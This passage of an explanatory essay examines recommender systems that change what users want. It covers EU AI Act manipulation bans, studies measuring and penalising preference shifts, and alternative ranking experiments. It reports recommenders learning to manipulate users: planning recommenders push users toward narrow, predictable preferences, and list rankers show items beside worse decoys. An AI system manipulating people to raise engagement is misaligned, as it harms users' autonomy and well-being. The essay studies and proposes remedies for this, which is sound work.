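which requires w to be more than 4/7, or about 57%. But if the recommender could create an obsession that her later self valued at 30, any weight above 1/7, or about 14%, would be enough. A system that used this rule to choose among changes would therefore favour the ones that create the strongest desires. The sum also assumes that we can measure the two selves' preferences on one scale, which philosophers dispute.

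John Christman suggested in 1991 that we look instead at how a desire develops. Roughly, a desire is a person's own if she would not have resisted its development had she paid attention to how it was happening. The user might well have accepted a gradual introduction to arias but objected to an app that watched for her good moods. Asking whether she would have resisted the process is better than asking whether she likes the result, although someone has to answer the question before the change has affected her judgment.

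Later approval therefore counts most when it confirms an earlier agreement. If she had asked the app to teach her to enjoy opera, and could easily give it up, her satisfaction would be good evidence that the app had done what she wanted. Without that request, it would show only that she likes who she has become.

### What the EU has banned

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, prohibits selling or using an AI system that meets all of the following conditions:

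- It uses "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
- It has "the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour" of a person or group.
- It does so by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", which leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- This causes, or "is reasonably likely to cause", someone "significant harm".

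Article 5(1)(b) separately bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". This ban also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but it doesn't require that people be less able to make an informed decision. Recommenders can fall under both bans because the Act's definition of an AI system, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter II*, lists recommendations among the outputs.

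The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret "purposefully" broadly. No human needs to have intended the manipulation, because a system can learn manipulative techniques from its data or its rewards. A technique that people are aware of but cannot resist, such as a guilt trip, could also count as manipulative. Incidental manipulation falls outside the ban if the provider has taken suitable precautions against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over how the law is interpreted.

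The one-sided feed would probably not be prohibited, because its effect on the reader is incidental and a mistaken opinion about a street is not in itself significant harm. The accuracy of its articles would not be a defence, since the Commission accepts that true information can mislead through its presentation. A similar feed about a more dangerous subject could be prohibited. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (Krook, 2025) cites the case of a British teenager to whom Instagram and Pinterest had recommended material about self-harm, which a coroner found had contributed to her death. Her death is clearly significant harm, but a regulator would still have to show that the recommender used a prohibited technique.

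The selective count of friends' likes would also fall outside the ban if it only brought an adult back for a few minutes. It might be illegal if it led a child into compulsive use. One of the Commission's examples of a banned system is a game that analyses each child's behaviour and uses unpredictable rewards to encourage excessive play, which leaves less time for sleep, exercise and schoolwork.

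Creating the love of opera would be legal, because it does no significant harm. If the planner had instead created a ruinous taste for gambling, the user's later approval would not help the company, because the ban has no exception for later approval. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed allowing subliminal techniques for approved therapy if people had given specific informed consent beforehand, but the final wording of Article 5(1)(a) omits that exception.

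Franklin and colleagues, writing about the 2023 draft, objected that it covered distortions of behaviour but not of preferences. A system could change what people want now and affect what they do only much later. The final text still refers to behaviour, but the European Commission partly closes the gap by including effects on how people form opinions and beliefs, as well as harm that takes time to appear. It is unclear how a court would treat someone whose preferences have already shifted. Her decisions may be well informed and fit what she now wants, but she would not have made them if the system had not changed her preferences.

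Krook doubts that the Act will prevent harm that builds up through many seemingly insignificant conversations with a chatbot. The same worry applies to a feed, where each post may distort behaviour only slightly. The Commission recognises cumulative harm, but a regulator would still have to trace it to a manipulative technique. Breaches can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. This is partly why the Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly.

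The European Commission concluded in its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) that Article 5 already covers the most harmful uses of AI for addictive design, and promised to keep monitoring them. Most of the member states it consulted saw no need to change the list of bans, but they had little experience to judge from, because the rules for enforcing the bans were not due to apply until 2 August 2026.

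## How unwanted influence could be measured and reduced

To find out whether a recommender has changed what someone wants, a company or a regulator has to estimate what that person would have wanted without it. Making this estimate before release is safer, because a trial on real users could cause the change it was meant to detect. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to forecast preference shifts from records that platforms already keep.

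### Forecasting preference shifts before release

Their method has four steps:

1. The company trains a model on past records of what users saw and what they chose. The model estimates each user's current preferences, and a formula converts these into the chance of choosing each item on offer. Training adjusts the estimates until the predicted choices match the real ones.
2. The company simulates the new recommender. The recommender offers some items, the model predicts which one the user picks, and the company adds that choice to the user's record and repeats the process.
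3. The company compares the resulting preferences with a "safe" baseline. Carroll and colleagues use two baselines: the user's starting preferences, and the preferences the user would have developed with a random feed.
4. The company retrains the recommender so that departures from the baselines cost it points.

The retrained recommender maximises

E(now) + a·E(start) + b·E(random)

where E is the engagement that the chosen items would get from someone with the preferences in brackets, and a and b set how much the baselines count. Carroll and colleagues gave all three terms equal weight.

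For the user who acquired a love of opera, evenings of opera are worth 9 now and 2 by her starting preferences. Suppose they would be worth 3 by the preferences she would have developed with a random feed, and that comedy is worth 6 by all three standards. Opera wins by 9 to 6 on engagement alone, but comedy wins by 18 to 14 when the baselines are included. An obsession with opera worth 30 would still win, by 35 to 18. If a and b are equal, they have to be above about 3.4 for comedy to beat the obsession. The penalty therefore reduces the incentive to change people but doesn't eliminate it.

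Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users whose choices were more predictable if they had certain preferences. Predictable users engaged more, so a recommender that planned ahead could increase engagement by moving users towards those preferences.

| Engagement with the chosen items, judged by | Short-sighted | Planning | Short-sighted, penalised | Planning, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
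| Current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Starting preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Random-feed preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Total | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The ordinary planning recommender got the most engagement by driving users into a narrow range of preferences. What users ended up choosing had slightly negative value when judged by their starting preferences. The short-sighted recommender pushed users the same way, but less strongly.

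The penalty cut the planning recommender's engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this a slight loss, though few companies would agree. However, a company that currently uses a short-sighted recommender would lose only about 8% of its engagement by switching to the penalised planner.

### What the forecast depends on

For the figures in the table, Carroll and colleagues trained and scored the recommenders on the simulated users themselves. A real company would have only a learned model of its users, so they also trained recommenders on such a model. The learned model forecast a total of 15.15 for the penalised planner, close to the true 15.52. For the unpenalised planner it forecast 7.17, more than twice the true total of 3.36.

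The model therefore ranked the two recommenders correctly but badly underestimated the harm done by the worse one. This may be because a recommender that changes people a lot takes them into conditions that are rare in past data. A company that approved any recommender with a forecast above 5 would have approved the worse one.

The forecast also relies on the formula that links preferences to choices. In one test, using a wrong formula did little damage, and the error showed up as worse predictions of users' choices. But nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly, and a model can predict clicks well while being wrong about the reasons for them. Someone who stops watching videos about a diet may have lost interest, or may have learned that the diet doesn't work.

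Both baselines are debatable. Using the starting preferences penalises every change, including welcome ones. Using a random feed allows for some change, but the result depends on which videos the platform carries. If four-fifths of them show people arguing, a taste for watching arguments will count as natural.

Neither baseline accounts for whether the user wanted to change. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that remedies need this information. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences, such as wishing to enjoy opera. Without it, the method penalises a recommender equally for teaching someone to enjoy opera, whether or not they asked to learn.

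### Better understanding or exploitation?

A recommender can get more clicks by understanding its users better or by exploiting their weaknesses. Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding or Manipulation*, tried to separate the two in simulations. Each simulated user first scored every item separately, before using any recommender, so that neighbouring items and earlier viewing could not affect the scores. The researchers then trained recommenders and checked whether users clicked on the items they had originally favoured.

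Suppose one recommender gets 10 clicks, 8 of them on the user's favourites, and another gets 15 clicks, 9 of them on favourites. The second gets one more click on favourites and four more on items the user had not favoured. Zhu and colleagues treat this pattern, more clicks with a smaller share on favourites, as a sign of manipulation.

Manipulation appeared in recommenders that arrange a whole list together, when compared with those that score each item separately. One had learned to show an item alongside similar but worse ones, which made it look better. This tactic requires neither planning nor a change in the user's tastes. Recommenders also became more manipulative when they trained on records collected by a manipulative system, and the effect was stronger in more powerful models. A company that replaces a manipulative recommender could therefore recreate the problem by training the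 new one on the old one's data.

The measure can't distinguish exploitation from discovery, because someone who finds an unexpected new interest also clicks on items outside their original favourites. Real users also couldn't score millions of items, but a company could ask a sample of them to rate a few items outside the feed.

### Short-sighted training

The simplest remedy is to have the recommender optimize only for immediate results, so that it has no incentive to plan changes in its users. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes reinforcement learning for recommenders as largely experimental and not yet widely deployed. If so, most platforms already use something like this remedy, although some of the largest companies have reported using reinforcement learning.

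Short-sighted training doesn't prevent a recommender from influencing users as a side effect. X's reply predictor promoted ragebait without planning ahead, and the short-sighted recommender in Carroll and colleagues' simulation still influenced its users. Short-sighted training also doesn't prevent a company from selecting the versions that change people most, as Krueger and colleagues showed with population-based training.

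The drawback of rewarding a recommender only for the next visit is that it can't learn about benefits to users that take time to appear. In Facebook's year-long notification test, sending fewer notifications eventually left people more satisfied, which such a recommender would never discover.

### Giving no credit for changing the user

A path-specific objective lets a recommender plan but gives it no credit for engagement gained by changing the user's preferences. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calculates the reward for each action as if the user's preferences had developed as they would have after a default action.

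In the earlier two-day news example, an ordinary planner calculates 0.25 + 0.45 = 0.70 clicks for sensational news and 0.60 for balanced news, so it shows sensational news. A path-specific objective leaves out the change in the user's taste, which reduces the total for sensational news to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50, so the planner shows balanced news instead. The recommender will still respond if the user acquires a taste for sensational stories elsewhere, because each calculation starts from the user's present taste.

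A short-sighted recommender would make the same choices here. The advantage of a path-specific objective is that the recommender can still plan for other things. Farquhar and colleagues allowed the recommender in their simulation to benefit from users' loyalty, which grew when it made good recommendations, but not from changes in users' interests.

They also used the objective to choose between versions. In the two-week A/B test of the news app, the sensational version won with 6.1 clicks to the other's 4.2. If scored at the users' original click rate of 25%, the sensational version would get 3.5 and lose.

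Measuring unwanted influence is difficult because a company must work out what the user's preferences would otherwise have been. It can simulate a default recommender that it trusts, assume that preferences change as they usually would, or assume that they stay the same. Each option relies on assumptions because, over more than one step, experiments alone generally can't measure how much of an effect came through the user's preferences.

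All three slowed the drift in simulated users' interests by similar amounts, but none stopped it. They lost little accuracy and added less than 15% to training time. In this simulation, people become more interested in whatever they see, so even a random recommender changed their interests. Farquhar and colleagues say the method is safe only if accidental effects are unlikely to be harmful. If the posts that most interest someone also radicalise them, a recommender will radicalise them even if it has no incentive to.

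### Ranking on more than engagement

Engineers can define a collision for a self-driving car, and its sensors can detect one. Liu and Dean (2022), in *Engineering a Safer Recommender System*, point out that a recommender has no equally clear definition of an accident, and that clicks don't reveal whether a user is becoming depressed. One response is for a platform to survey a small sample of users about whether particular posts were worth their time, train a model to predict everyone else's answers, and add the prediction to the ranking score.

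With X's weights of August 2026, post A from the opening example, which gets likes, scores 0.10, and post B, which gets replies, scores 0.26. Suppose the user has a 60% chance of calling A worthwhile and a 20% chance of calling B worthwhile. If that chance is added to the score with a weight w, A ranks above B once w exceeds 0.4, because 0.10 + 0.6w is then greater than 0.26 + 0.2w.

A platform can reduce unwanted influence without losing users. *Ranking by Engagement and Non-Engagement Signals* (2025), by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, draws on a workshop with people from the industry. It concludes that ranking by engagement keeps users, but that adding survey answers and measures of quality can keep more of them.

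Survey answers, like a user's approval after a change, may reflect how the feed has already influenced the user. People who answer surveys may also differ from those who don't.

Other substitutes for simple engagement can fail too. In 2018 Facebook began prioritizing posts with long comments, hoping to encourage meaningful conversation. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that, according to internal research, the change had made the site more toxic and divisive. Liu and Dean suggest that long comments may not have been strongly linked to anger when Facebook developed the measure, and that people's responses to the new ranking strengthened the link. BuzzFeed's chief executive complained of pressure to "make bad content or underperform".

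### Controls that users operate

Users can also try to train the recommender by ignoring what they don't want. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) analyzes what this requires. It divides the user into a considered self and an impulsive self, as Kleinberg and colleagues do. The considered self decides whether to start on an item, and the impulsive self decides how long to stay.

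Suppose someone wants calm music while working, but a favourite singer distracts her. She listens to the singer for ten minutes at a time and to calm music for four. If she always accepts calm music, it brings the platform more listening time only if she accepts the singer less than 40% of the time. Until the recommender learns this pattern, she gives up songs she would have enjoyed at least a little. In Shirali's model, users who look far enough ahead find this sacrifice worthwhile, and the rest get what suits the platform.

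A button that lets users signal disinterest reduces the burden considerably, even though pressing it takes a little effort. But the model holds users' interests fixed, so it shows how users can correct a feed that neglects their interests but not how they can resist a feed that changes them.

*An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) applies a related measure, called Barrier-to-Exit, to Amazon's book recommendations. It estimates how much effort users must make to show that their preferences in a category have changed. The analysis covers users who changed, so it misses anyone who tried to and gave up.

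Controls help only if people can find and use them. In 2026, researchers at New York University and Northeastern University found that 66% of Instagram's safety tools for young people either didn't work or were too hard for them to find (Duffy, 2026, *Facebook and Instagram’s ‘addictive design’ may violate European law, EU Commission finds*). They also criticised time reminders that teenagers could easily dismiss. Meta replied that the reminders were working as intended and that parents could set strict limits.

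### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) report the largest independent test of alternative rankings, which they ran around the 2024 US election. They held a competition for new ranking methods, chose three winners and added two of their own. They then used a browser extension to test the five methods on Facebook, Reddit and X feeds over six months, with 9,386 participants, including a control group.

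| Method | Change to the feed | Change in affective polarisation, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raises posts and comments that show compassion, curiosity or reasoning | No clear effect |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also lowers insults and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces political posts with ones that defy stereotypes of each party | No clear effect |
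| Diverse Approval | Replaces political posts with ones that a language model expects both parties' supporters to value | No clear effect |
| Add News | Adds news from 95 credible and politically varied outlets | −0.044 |

Taken together, the five methods reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Stray and colleagues compare this with the 2.1-point change that Piccardi and colleagues found in their ten-day experiment on X, but that figure measured only warmth towards the other party, while part of the 1.5-point change came from people feeling less warmly towards their own.

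Stray and colleagues preregistered ten main outcomes. With ten independent tests, there is about a 40% chance of at least one false positive at the usual significance threshold, and the effect on polarisation only just met that threshold. However, the estimates for all five methods were in the same direction. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

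The effects on use were small. Participants spent about 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. The increase on X suggests that its existing ranking did not maximize the time people spent there. X could apparently have made its users slightly less hostile without reducing that time.

Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly with Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. These methods replaced some content with posts from accounts that people didn't follow, which may have removed things they valued. The Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic method reduced polarisation without making people's reported experiences worse by a statistically significant amount, so it looks like the most promising of the five.

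The extension worked only on desktop computers, and only 3,739 people completed the final survey, though dropout did not differ noticeably between the groups. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, because creators would then have a reason to make their posts less divisive. But creators may adapt in unexpected ways, as Facebook's experience with long comments shows.

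### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to carry out the risk assessments mentioned earlier at least once a year, and before launching features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Unlike Article 5 of the AI Act, it doesn't require a regulator to show that a platform used a manipulative technique. A company could use a forecast like Carroll and colleagues' in its risk assessments, but the Digital Services Act doesn't require one.

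These platforms must also offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling, which is the automated analysis of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests. A chronological feed or a list of what is most popular with everyone can meet this requirement. The profiled version can remain the default. Switching to a chronological feed may not undo earlier influence, as the X experiment found. On Facebook, switching exposed people to more content from untrustworthy sources.

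In February 2026, the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design broke the Act. It suggested that TikTok phase out infinite scrolling, introduce effective screen-time breaks and adapt its recommender, according to Computer Weekly's *European Commission*. TikTok called the findings "categorically false". In Stokel-Walker (2026), *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, the researcher Cecilia Isola expects a long process because appeals over earlier findings have taken a year or more.

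In July the Commission reached a similar preliminary finding about Facebook and Instagram, citing autoplay, infinite scrolling, notifications and personalised recommendations. Meta disputes the finding and points to protections it has introduced for teenagers. Duffy reports that a final decision against Meta could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide revenue, or more than $12 billion. Earlier that year, two US juries found that Meta had intentionally addicted and harmed young users.

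Another case, against TikTok, concerns both what the recommender shows and how long it keeps people watching. On 6 November, Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reported that the EU had told TikTok to change its main feed. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* attributes the suspected breach to the recommender itself. In a post on 30 November, the European Commission (2026) still described this finding as preliminary.
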